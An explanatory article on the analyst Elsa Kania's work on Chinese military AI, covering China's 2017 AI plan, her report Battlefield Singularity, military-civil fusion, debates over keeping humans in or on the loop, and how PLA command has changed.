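# Elsa Kania on Chinese Military AI and the "AI Arms Race"

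## Who is Elsa Kania, and what background does her work assume?

Elsa B. Kania is an American political scientist who studies the Chinese military and its use of new technology. She works mostly from publicly available Chinese-language sources, such as military newspapers, officers' journal articles, textbooks and government plans. She repeatedly makes two arguments. The first, set out at length in her report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), is that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, takes artificial intelligence seriously and expects it to change how armies fight. The second is that "arms race" is the wrong name for what the United States and China are doing. An arms race is a military build-up in which rivals rapidly expand their forces in response to each other. She sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the whole economy, including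 weapons.

Kania does not conclude that the competition is safe. In 2019, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, she called the development of autonomous weapons in both countries "quite concerning" and talked about the need to reinforce strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis.

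Her interest in the PLA goes back to Harvard College, where she wrote a thesis on how its strategic thinking about information warfare had evolved. The thesis won the James Gordon Bennett Prize, according to CSET's profile *Elsa Kania*. She also studied in Beijing on a Boren scholarship, funded by the US government. The China scholar Andrew Erickson (2021), in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*, lists her early jobs: an internship at the cybersecurity company FireEye, a summer as an analyst at the Department of Defense, and a post at the consultancy Long Term Strategy Group. By November 2017 she was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy think tank. Around 2019 she was also a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In May 2020, The Wire China's profile *Elsa Kania on how the US can mitigate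 risk responsibly* called her one of the most prominent voices analysing US-China relations.

*Elsa Kania Bio* (2023), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes Kania as a PhD candidate in Harvard's Department of Government, studying military learning and innovation in comparative perspective. The commission advises Congress and had twice heard her testify. Her finished dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, is about how one army, China's, commands its forces. In November 2026 CNAS's profile *Elsa B. Kania* still listed her as an adjunct senior fellow, and the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, also named her one of its 2026 research fellows. Most of these institutions advise or belong to the American defence establishment, so her doubts about the phrase "arms race" come from inside it.

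### A Party army and its vocabulary

The Communist Party founded the PLA in 1927, before the People's Republic existed, and won the civil war with it in 1949. It has remained the Party's army. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) on the political system, the PLA, the paramilitary police and the militia all "formally and explicitly serve the Party, not the country". The Party commands them through its Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs.

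That commission had 11 members when Xi came to power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) on the PLA, and by July 2026 it had one besides Xi. In *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Party's Politburo in October 2026, after Xi had purged two of the country's top generals.

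Phrases such as "the PLA believes" in Kania's work are shorthand. The CMC sets the direction, and officers, military academics and engineers then write about it and do not all agree. Kania warned of this in a footnote to her 2017 report, adding that the PLA did not then appear to have a formal AI strategy beyond a general commitment to military innovation. An officer's article in a PLA journal is much stronger evidence of what people in the institution are discussing than of what the PLA will buy or do.

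Chinese military writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. The first is mechanization, the adoption of engines, armour, and modern ships and aircraft. The second is informatization (信息化), building the forces around information technology, networks and precision weapons, which has been a guiding principle of PLA modernization since the mid-2000s. The PLA expects the third stage to be intelligentization (智能化), in which AI matters to warfare as much as information technology does now. Xi's goal for 2027 is to "accelerate" informatization and intelligentization together, with modernization "basically" complete by 2035 and a "world-class" force by 2049.

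In a June 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, Kania reported a finer division from Major General Wang Kebin, former head of the informatization department of the PLA's old General Staff. Wang split China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. An army first puts computers into its ships, aircraft and command posts, then links them so that data from one sensor can reach a commander or weapon elsewhere. Only then does it have enough data to need software that can sort it at machine speed. Kania judged that the PLA had managed the first step, was making gradual progress on the second, and was still speculating about AI and experimenting with it.

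Chinese planners apply the term "intelligentization" to courts, factories and traffic as well as to the military, so its appearance in a government document does not by itself show that the document is about weapons. In 2017, Kania used "AI" to mean narrow AI, built for particular tasks. She included machine learning, older rule-based expert systems, computer vision and robotic swarms.

Military-civil fusion (军民融合), another official term, is China's national strategy for sharing technology, people and resources between the civilian and defence sectors. In the 2017 report, Kania described it as a way to build military capabilities and promote economic growth at once, by creating standing links among the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities. (English writers also translate the term as "integration", and she used both words that year.) Chinese leaders had wanted something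 like this for decades, but Xi made it a priority and in early 2017 took personal charge of a new commission to direct it. The term describes an aim, so a Chinese company's existence under the policy does not show that the company works for the PLA. Even in her June 2017 essay, which took the strategy very seriously, Kania mentioned "continued bureaucratic obstacles".

### The American strategy that PLA writers studied

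Much of the PLA's early thinking about AI began with reading about the United States, mainly about the Third Offset. This Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s sought a new military edge through AI, autonomy and related technologies. Its chief advocate was Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. In a 2016 speech in Brussels, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he explained that to offset an opponent is to look for a different kind of advantage instead of matching it "tank for tank, plane for plane."

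By his account, the United States had done this twice. In the 1950s it relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. Once the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear arms, the threat to use those weapons stopped being credible. From 1975 the Pentagon turned to guided munitions and the "battle networks" that direct them. A battle network consists of sensors that find things, a command system for deciding how to respond, and forces that act. Work's example was Britain in the Second World War, with its radar stations, underground command posts and fighter squadrons. The third offset would put AI and autonomy inside such networks.

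Work promised that the machines would only "empower humans" and would not decide independently to use lethal force. Specialists classify such arrangements by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action; with a human *on* the loop, a person supervises and can intervene; with the human *out* of the loop, no person takes part in the decision. Some PLA writers questioned early on how long Work's promise could hold. They foresaw a "battlefield singularity", a point where combat moves too fast for human decision-making, and Kania took the title of her report from them.

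The Third Offset was aimed at China from the start. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), traces it to a worry that while American forces fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had built long-range air defences and missiles that would make it much harder for the United States to bring its forces into a war in Asia or Europe. The bodies that Work set up to promote the idea wound down in 2017, though the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its tenets. The RAND historians thought it was too early to say whether it had achieved an offset.

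PLA writers followed all this closely. In her Strategy Bridge essay, Kania cites a January 2016 article in the PLA's newspaper on the coming "intelligentization military revolution", along with detailed Chinese studies of Deep Green. Deep Green was a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build software that would help a commander compare options by predicting their results. Intelligentization therefore drew in part on American plans to stay ahead of China, although Americans would soon read about it as a Chinese plan to overtake them. Kania still expected the two approaches to diverge, because the PLA has its own traditions of command and of thinking about war.

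### The plan of July 2017

The Chinese document that Americans came to know best was a civilian one, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 20 July 2017, only in Chinese. Kania, who had been following Chinese technology plans, noticed it when it came out and helped to organise a translation. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the English text in *Full Translation* on 1 August, with Kania and Paul Triolo as the other two translators. The plan sets targets in three steps.

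| By | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

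The trillion RMB for 2030 came to about $150 billion at the time.

Defence takes up very little of the text. Military-civil integration is one of six "focus tasks" and gets a single paragraph. In it, the drafters asked for AI to support command decisions, "military deduction" (a literal rendering of a Chinese term for wargaming) and equipment, and for easier two-way transfer of technology between the military and civilian sectors. National defence is otherwise mentioned only in passing. Farming, hospitals, courts, care for the elderly and traffic together get far more detail. Anyone who wanted to know how the PLA meant to use AI had to look elsewhere, and Kania's report was written to fill that gap.

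The drafters also acknowledged weaknesses. They wrote that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". Officials seeking money for a programme have a reason to emphasise shortfalls, so they may have overstated some of these. The shortage of people looks real, though. Kania cited LinkedIn figures from early 2017 that put 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. These figures surely undercount China, where far fewer people use LinkedIn, but the Chinese figure would have to be too low by a factor of 17 to close the gap.

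On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kania said that much of the language in China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was meant for officials at home, and that Chinese science plans often call on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of something. As far as she could tell, the Chinese government never translated the plan. She saw it as part of a wider effort to keep a slowing economy growing. She also named two events of 2016 that seem to have prompted it. AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the Obama administration released its own research plan for AI, which may have been read more widely in Beijing than in Washington.

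Her fellow translator Rogier Creemers made a similar argument under the heading "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning" in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a companion analysis he wrote with Triolo and colleagues. But the plan was more than talk. Ministries, provinces and cities followed it with plans of their own, and Kania thought the resources behind them did "merit some concern". In December 2017 the industry ministry issued guidance for the years to 2020, which Triolo and Kania also translated in *Translation: Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

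### From dismissal to alarm

Few Americans in 2017 read the plan that calmly. For years the usual view in Washington had been that China copied and could not invent. Gentile and colleagues recall that when Work began his campaign in 2014, the idea that China was a strategic competitor was still "somewhat heretical" in the Pentagon. Opinion then changed quickly. In 2019 Kania described a swing from "outright skepticism and dismissal that China could innovate" towards the opposite extreme, with people anxious that China was winning in AI, 5G and quantum computing.

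The translation contributed to the change. DigiChina, the project behind it, recalled that governments and markets worldwide "took notice" of the 2030 goal, and the US Air Force's China institute reissued the text as *In Their Own Words*. Retelling also made the goal sound more ambitious. The podcast host remembered it as a plan to "dominate" AI by 2030, but the translated targets don't use that word. Helen Toner, then Kania's colleague at CSET, found the sequence of events "a little bit farcical": the Obama White House published its AI papers, Beijing decided it needed a strategy because the Americans had one, and after a change of president Americans worried that China had a strategy and they did not.

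Military-civil fusion also drew wider attention. Kania and the researcher Lorand Laskai wrote in January 2021, in a passage that Erickson reproduces, that it had once been a niche topic for people who followed Chinese military technology. Under President Trump, the vice president and the secretary of state gave speeches about it, and officials used it to justify measures ranging from banning Huawei from American networks to pressing Google and Microsoft to stop working with Chinese partners.

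Kania thought the attention was overdue but some of the resulting assessments were inflated, and her own writing from 2017 reflects both views. She opened her June essay with China's aspiration to surpass the United States and noted that China already produced more AI research, measured by papers published and cited. By November, after she had worked on the translation, she repeated the point about volume but added that quantity need not mean quality and that China still lagged in cutting-edge research.

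## What did "Battlefield Singularity" find?

CNAS published *Battlefield Singularity* on 28 November 2017, four months after the State Council released its AI plan. Kania wrote it from open sources, mostly in Chinese: government plans, military newspapers and journals, technical papers and patents. To find out who was working on drone swarms, for example, she searched patents on Google for the terminology and listed the institutes behind them. She also spoke to academics at the PLA's National Defense University. In August 2017 she visited the Military Museum in Beijing, where one exhibit showed a swarm of drones attacking an aircraft carrier.

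Kania acknowledged that sources like these rarely show whether a system worked. She could not judge how sophisticated the systems were without more technical detail, assumed that some research had left no public trace, and called her analysis "somewhat speculative". She covered only narrow AI, and the PLA had no single AI strategy at the time. She put less emphasis on the fact that readers cannot check some of her claims. Where she writes that the PLA "is funding" some line of research, her endnote often only offers the sources on request. Outsiders still cannot accurately measure how far AI has entered PLA forces, according to *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a later chapter from the National Bureau of Asian Research.

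### What the PLA learned from a board game

The PLA usually learns about modern war by studying other countries' wars, but Kania found that its early thinking about AI owed more to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. In Go, a Chinese board game, two players compete to surround territory with stones. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described how the program learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. Its "policy networks" chose moves, and its "value networks" judged how good a position was. Some of its tactics were new to human players. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to it in May 2017, said that some moves "would never happen in a human to human match".

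Within weeks of Lee's defeat, the journal *China Military Science* summarised a workshop on the match, with participants from the PLA's top academies. That August the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in planning and command. Armies had used computers for calculation for decades, but Go seemed to require the kind of judgement officers thought of as their own, and a machine had now beaten the best humans at it. In June 2017 two writers in the PLA's newspaper, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

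The same two writers also explained the limits of their analogy, though Kania reports these sixteen pages after quoting the analogy itself. AlphaGo could produce as much data as it needed by playing against itself, because those were real games of Go. An army struggles to assemble complete data even about its own forces, and has far less about an enemy's. Both Go players can also see the whole board, while commanders work in the "fog of war" against people who behave unpredictably. Chen and Zhou thought that the "art of command", which requires creativity, was still beyond automation.

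An army can try to make up for the shortage of data by simulating battles, but an AI system trained that way learns the simulation designers' beliefs about the enemy, including their mistakes. Kania saw a tendency in the PLA towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI, but she also cited officers who warned in print that AI was not "all powerful".

### Five uses, and how good the evidence is

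Kania sorted the PLA's projects into five areas, running roughly from those closest to use to those furthest away.

Unmanned vehicles came first, and swarms were the most visible part of that work. In November 2016 CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones that communicated and coordinated with one another. In June 2017 it launched 119 by catapult. Swarms appeal to militaries because they cost less than the defences needed to stop them and can keep going after losing many members. Kania thought the PLA might use them to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. However, CETC had only shown formation flying, and the attack on a missile launcher that accompanied media reports of the 2016 test was computer animation. Kania was also unsure how sophisticated a private company's display of 1,000 drones in Guangzhou was, and whether it had any link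 to the military.

Kania found similar work at sea, including an unmanned survey boat that first sailed in the South China Sea in 2013 and an underwater glider that had just finished a three-month mission. For missiles, she had little evidence beyond the makers' own statements. One designer promised cruise missiles with "a very high level of AI and automation" in an English-language newspaper, which she took as a sign that the message was for Western readers.

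The second area was intelligence processing. Machine learning could sort the data that informatization had produced, for instance by scanning satellite images. Some of this technology was probably already in use. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, had held a licence to do business with the PLA since 2014. YaTrans, a translation company, had supplied its software to the Ministry of State Security and one of the PLA's regional commands. Intelligence analysts can use a commercial translation program with little change. Combining data from different sensors was harder, partly because the PLA's services kept their data in separate systems.

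Kania's account of information warfare relied largely on patents and technical papers. Researchers at a PLA university had used machine learning to detect attacks that flood a network with traffic. A military institute had patented a way to search software for weaknesses, which could serve defence or attack. A patent shows that someone developed a method, but not that any unit uses it. Kania also expected the PLA to pursue "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a system learns to counter unfamiliar radar or radio signals, and she named several institutes as "likely" to be working on it.

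War-gaming matters more to the PLA than to most large militaries because China has not fought a war since 1979. CNAS's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) describes "intense concerns" about "peace disease", the fear that long peace has left the force unready. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University was studying how an AI could play the enemy in computerized war games. In September 2017, a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat top human teams 7 to 1 at a national war-gaming final. Kania (2019) later traced this use of AI partly to AlphaGo, and noted that people and machines had since played thousands of rounds. The 2017 final is the only direct test against humans in her evidence, and because a war game has fixed rules and a clear winner, the result doesn't show how the program would handle the problems of real war that Chen and Zhou raised.

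The last area was support for commanders' decisions, which Kania thought might set the PLA apart. Her main example was Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology, whose team had been working since 2006 on software to speed up planning. By December 2015 the team had reportedly supplied a new system to some units, at least as an experiment. Chinese media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders, but the evidence for the system is mostly that praise. Kania found no detailed account of what it did, and could not get hold of a book Liu had apparently co-written on the subject. She had better evidence that the PLA was interested in such systems, including the published Chinese studies of Deep Green and a conversation in which an academic at the National Defense University asked her about the programme.

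So her evidence was thinnest on the use of AI that she considered most distinctive. She seems to have been right at least about the PLA's interest in it. When NDU Press (2025) reviewed the PLA newspaper's articles from 2023, decision-making came up more often than unmanned weapons. But her sources could not establish how good the software was in 2017.

### When people become too slow

Kania took the idea of a "battlefield singularity" from a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College. The reasoning starts from the "OODA loop", the American colonel John Boyd's term for a fighter's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its opponent has finished responding. AI shortens the first steps by sorting sensor data, and it can then propose or make a decision. As everything else gets faster, the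 human becomes the slowest part of the cycle. Eventually a side that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't, which gives both sides a reason to stop asking for it, even if both would prefer to keep people involved.

PLA writers have continued to make the point about speed. PLA Daily (2021) put the cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost nothing in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, where drones both found and struck targets. These were very different wars, so the figures are better evidence of how the PLA sees the trend than of the trend itself.

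Suppose 119 drones, the size of CETC's second swarm, attack a ship, and one officer must approve each shot. At 5 seconds per approval, approving a shot at every drone takes 595 seconds, or about 10 minutes. If the attack lasts one minute, the officer can approve 12 shots, and the ship never fires at the other 107 drones. Ten officers could just keep up if they divided the targets perfectly. Otherwise the captain has to authorise the system in advance to fire at anything that fits a description, while somebody watches and can switch it off. That person is "on" the loop rather than "in" it, and may not be able to supervise much when the system fires two shots a second.

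The argument is also strongest in cases like this example, where a defender faces many obvious targets at once. Militaries had already automated much of this work, and Kania cites air defence and ship-based missile defence. The arithmetic does not imply that a general must let a machine decide whether to start a battle, since that decision can usually wait more than a minute. Kania thought the critical question was which missions need automation and which it would make more dangerous. She expected that keeping a human fully in the loop would become a liability in some missions.

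Kania's summary goes further than Chen's article on one point. By her account, Chen expected commanders to keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions, an arrangement known as a human *on* the loop. In her summary, she writes that the PLA could be less averse to taking people *out* of the loop. Other PLA writers did discuss that possibility, but she doubted that the PLA agreed on it and thought the PLA was unlikely to move to "full" autonomy soon. The idea of a singularity in war also appears outside China. In *Hyperwar*, Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, uses the same word for combat too fast for humans to follow.

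Kania also saw a difficulty with keeping humans "in" the loop. An officer may approve every strike but base those decisions on intelligence that machine learning has selected and interpreted. An error or enemy tampering at that stage could mislead the officer, even though a human still decides whether to fire.

### Would PLA commanders trust the machines?

Kania thought that how much the PLA automated would depend on more than speed. She drew two opposing predictions from how its officers treat one another.

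PLA commanders tend to centralize decisions and distrust their subordinates. Information technology had made this worse by letting senior officers bypass the intermediate ranks and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Such commanders might see software as more reliable than a poorly trained subordinate. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, commander of the Northern Theater Command's army forces, had written that big data could make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Robert Work expected authoritarian governments in general to trust software over people, because they "believe people are weaknesses in the machine".

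But commanders who won't delegate to junior officers may also be unwilling to delegate to computers. The CMC kept its missiles and its space and cyber forces under its own direct control, and Kania thought the same instinct could make it wary of autonomous systems. The PLA's loyalty to the Party is another complication. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, which one of them called "corrupt and incompetent". The episode shows how little tolerance there is for software that behaves unexpectedly.

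Kania thought it was too early to choose between the two predictions. They are hard to test as they stand, because almost any outcome would fit one or the other. Both could be right, depending on whose judgement the machine replaces. Senior officers could welcome software that takes over their juniors' decisions but resist software that takes over their own. The tension has lasted. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) describes a PLA newspaper that insists on human authority while Xi purges the commanders who would exercise it.

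### How strong was China's position?

In Kania's comparison, the PLA seemed likely to spread AI throughout the force, much as it had done with information technology, whereas the Pentagon was concentrating on a few immediate tasks, above all Project Maven. That project aimed to automate the analysis of drone video and to have an algorithm in a war zone by the end of 2017. American officials called their people the "number one advantage", while the PLA might use AI to make up for weaknesses in its personnel. Complex systems, however, often need better-trained people rather than fewer people.

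Kania also found little discussion of law and ethics in PLA writing, and suspected that such concerns would restrain the PLA less than the Americans. The suspicion is reasonable, but a gap in published articles is weak evidence for it. China had called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons in December 2016, but Kania doubted that this position would bind the PLA much, which has tended to treat international law as a tool of "legal warfare".

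Kania's boldest claim was that China's structural advantages in data, talent and national planning could let it overtake the United States. Her evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others.

Data is the weakest of these advantages for military purposes. Kania cited a projection that China would hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030. Most of that would come from civilian life, and a system cannot learn to recognise an enemy submarine from shopping or traffic records. She made a similar point, noting that the value of data depends on context and that the PLA might struggle to collect and share what it needed. Synthetic data might also make volume matter less.

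"Battlefield Singularity" contains strong evidence both for and against Chinese strength in AI talent. Chinese teams had dominated ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017, and Chinese and American researchers had about the same number of papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2017. These results are hard to reconcile with the old idea that China could only copy. Yet the LinkedIn figures showed a 17-fold American lead and put China only seventh in the world for AI positions, and China's specialists had less experience. The word "potential" is important in Kania's phrase "potential human talent resources", because China had a shortage in 2017, though its large population and new degree programmes might produce an advantage in ten years.

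Unlike the talent, the planning was already in place. China had national targets, Xi's commission on military-civil fusion, and new joint laboratories, while the Pentagon had to court technology companies that did not always want its business. But Kania gives good reasons to discount this advantage too. Military-civil fusion had often been "far from reality", because the PLA preferred to buy from state defence firms and private companies had trouble meeting its standards. The PLA's earlier drive for informatization had brought real progress but also waste and corruption, and its services could now use "intelligentization" as a slogan when competing for money. Kania could not produce a credible estimate of total spending, so she could not show that the plans had enough funding.

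This evidence supports the view that China was a serious competitor with a plausible route to parity, but not Kania's conclusion that it was already "a true peer competitor" in AI. She acknowledged in the same sentence that the United States was still ahead.

Most of her recommendations concern what the United States should do at home, so they hold up even if she overrated China. She objected to a proposed 10% cut, to $175 million, in the National Science Foundation's funding for intelligent systems, and wanted more money for basic research. She called for scholarships, more effort to attract the world's best researchers, and short fellowships that would let AI specialists work in government. She thought the Pentagon should run war games against opponents with different command cultures and test AI systems thoroughly before fielding them. She also warned of "destabilizing arms race dynamics"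 and proposed talks with China on the risks.

Kania was cautious about technology controls. She supported closer review of Chinese investments where the risk was clear, and suggested that targeted measures could restrict hardware such as specialised machine-learning chips. But she thought that controlling the spread of knowledge and the movement of people would be difficult or impossible, and that broad restrictions could damage America's own research. She also thought that even a complete cut-off would not remove the challenge, because China could increasingly innovate without foreign help.

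## How has her picture of the PLA changed since 2017?

In 2017 Kania listed military-civil fusion among China's structural advantages, though she acknowledged that it was often "far from reality". By 2019 she was stressing how far it fell short, and since 2023 she has partly returned to her earlier view. Her view of PLA command has changed without reversing. In 2017 she left open whether the PLA's habit of central control would help or hinder its use of AI, and she now argues that outsiders have underestimated how much that habit can change.

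### Military-civil fusion

In August 2019 Kania published another article in The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. She wrote that real fusion "seems to remain more aspirational at present", although Americans sometimes discussed the strategy as though China had already carried it out. China had also borrowed much of the strategy from the United States. The CMC's science and technology commission looked like a counterpart to DARPA. Its new unit in Shenzhen was meant to exploit commercial technology quickly, and some Chinese reports called it "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley. Chinese researchers apply the term "military-civil fusion" to the American system too, and Kania's Chinese colleagues claimed to be puzzled that Washington objected to China's version.

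She did see real differences between the two countries. American links between companies and the military grew over decades, starting in the Second World War, and American companies can refuse to take part. Beijing was trying to build such links through state planning, much faster and with a wider scope. For instance, Chinese shipping companies had joined sea-transport drills that would be useful practice for a landing on Taiwan.

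She and Laskai developed the argument in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, which CNAS published in January 2021. Earlier versions of the policy, dating back to Deng Xiaoping's time, had mostly disappointed. Kania and Laskai therefore read Xi's personal attention to it as a sign of trouble, since a leader has little reason to put a national commission in charge of a policy that already works.

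Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. Their roles were mainly auxiliary. State-owned conglomerates protected their monopolies, and civilian customers often paid better. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, could not get the necessary licences, which shut out many of China's leading technology firms.

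China's legislature had put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and still had not passed one, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the strategy back. Yet Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had both said that Chinese law obliged companies to share technology with the military. The investor Peter Thiel said that an amendment to China's constitution required it. Kania and Laskai traced his claim to the constitution of the Communist Party, which binds only Party members and includes fusion in a list of strategies.

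Kania and Laskai accepted that the Party does not need a law to take what it wants, but they doubted that coercion would be enough. A modern weapon may have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, who have to keep cooperating. Companies also stall. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi supplied it as paper printouts. The point about parts applies better to a warship than to software, though, because an official who obtains a company's trained image-recognition model has much of what a military user needs, at least until the model goes out of date.

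By April 2023 Kania sounded more worried. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she called fusion "a critical enabler of China's rise as a global military power" and said its scope and scale were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". She still thought it was incomplete and had worked better in new industries than in traditional defence manufacturing. By then the Shenzhen unit had opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi and had supported work on drone swarms. Interviewed in Minnich's *China's Military Bet on the Future* (2025), she saw "greater success" in helping start-ups sell to the PLA. Lee's *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (2025) also credits the strategy with speeding up the PLA's modernization.

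Kania did not publish a newer figure to replace the 2%, so the change in her tone is hard to check. Both views could be right, because a small share of firms might include the drone makers and satellite companies that matter most. The funding figures she gave also differ widely. In 2021 she and Laskai cited an estimate of $68.5 billion for more than 35 fusion funds, and warned that some funds might claim more than they had raised. In her 2023 testimony she put the funding between about 2016 and 2020 at "several billion dollars". The first figure counts money the funds expected to distribute over several years, but such a large gap shows how little outsiders know about actual spending.

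### Overtaking on the turn

Kania's 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* is about why the PLA wants AI. She places its interest within the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the idea that new technology, combined with new organisation and tactics, sometimes changes war enough to upset the ranking of military powers. PLA leaders believe such a revolution is under way and want to use it to overtake the United States. They often call this "overtaking on the turn" (弯道超车), because a corner gives a trailing car its best chance to pass a more powerful one. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the CMC's science and technology commission, described military intelligentization in these terms in October 2017.

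She also used the Chinese case to test academic theories of why armies innovate. One group of theories, associated with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, holds that states under pressure from rivals copy the most successful military of the day. That fits how the PLA began, with close study of the Third Offset. Other scholars focus on a country's bureaucracies or strategic culture and expect two armies to use the same invention differently. Their approach better explains the divergence she had predicted since 2017, and she now gave a further reason to expect it, the wars the PLA prepares for.

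Kania was also more cautious about sources in the article than in the 2017 report. She noted that PLA authors use "intelligentization" inconsistently. She did not consider Chen Hanghui's article on the battlefield singularity official or entirely authoritative, although similar ideas kept appearing elsewhere. A later CSET study of the obstacles that Chinese defence experts describe supports her caution: the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and its definitions were "purposefully vague", which makes progress hard to measure.

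Kania was already worried in April 2020 about how China labeled its weapons. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper published with the Brookings Institution, she observed that the weapons China advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in unmanned vehicles and missiles, and that it was difficult to judge how sophisticated they were.

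People and data were further constraints. PLA authors called data the "lifeblood" of intelligentized warfare. Around the start of 2018, the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institution, gathered more than 120 "urgently needed" researchers from across the force. Such a transfer strengthens one institute but does not increase the total number of scientists in the PLA.

### Changing command without a war

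In her dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, Kania asks how and why the PLA's approach to command has changed along with technology over its modern history. She concludes that the changes amount to a revolution, whereas Western scholars and officers have mostly expected an army under Party control to remain centralised and inflexible. The changes are puzzling because the PLA made them without a recent war to learn from and despite its own bureaucracy.

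Kania attributes the changes to "ideation", the process of developing ideas about how technology will change war. Senior leaders set priorities, then strategists, officers and scientists debate what a technology implies, turn their conclusions into concepts and spread these through the force. She argues that ideation explains the full extent of the changes better than strategic culture, civil-military relations, bureaucratic organisation or the copying of foreign armies.

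She compares these explanations using process tracing, which means reconstructing the steps that led to a decision and checking whether the supposed cause influenced them. Her five cases are the PLA's command concepts, structures, political work (the Party's activity within the ranks), information systems, and training and education of commanders. Another chapter covers the current debate about AI.

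She finds that Chinese leaders weigh the benefits of autonomy against the political risk, and loosen or tighten control depending on the kind and level of warfare. They could, for example, let a ship's captain rely on automated defences while keeping every decision about nuclear missiles for themselves. This is a better answer than either of the predictions she presented in 2017.

The theory is harder to establish than the changes. All five cases come from one army, and Kania claims only that the theory should extend to other major areas of Chinese innovation. The evidence also comes largely from textbooks, journals and military media. Experts wrote these sources, so an explanation based on experts' ideas will tend to look strong. Arguments over budgets and promotions leave fewer public traces, so the bureaucratic explanation is harder to support from these sources.

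*Command Confrontation*, Kania's June 2025 paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, covers part of this history. In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project to automate command in the missile force, and the CMC extended it to the rest of the PLA in 1978. The early systems had trouble sharing information across the services, so the PLA developed a common platform in the 2000s. In 2016 it set up regional joint commands that operate in peacetime much as they would in war.

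Commanders were a harder problem. From 2015 Chinese leaders complained of "five incapables": some officers could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA responded by holding more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and trying to teach junior commanders to use their initiative. Its own commentators still write that it has not "fully resolved" the problem, though Kania thinks the progress deserves credit.

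The PLA created the Strategic Support Force in December 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and in 2021 Kania and John Costello described it as integral to the PLA's plans for future wars. In April 2024 the PLA split it into three forces that report directly to the CMC. Kania presents one of them, the Cyberspace Force, as the next stage of development, but the PLA may equally have broken up the Strategic Support Force because its original design did not work.

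Her dissertation ends by warning that complex new systems may create friction that cancels out the faster decisions they were meant to bring, and may make accidents, misperception and instability in a crisis more likely. In the 2025 paper she describes one way this could happen, which PLA authors call the "cocoon room effect". A learning algorithm shows people more of what they have already looked at, until they see only a narrow slice of events. For example, a commander might keep opening reports of enemy ship movements during a tense week. The software moves similar reports to the top, and the commander stops seeing reports of ships returning to port. Although every report is true, the commander now sees what looks like preparation for an attack.

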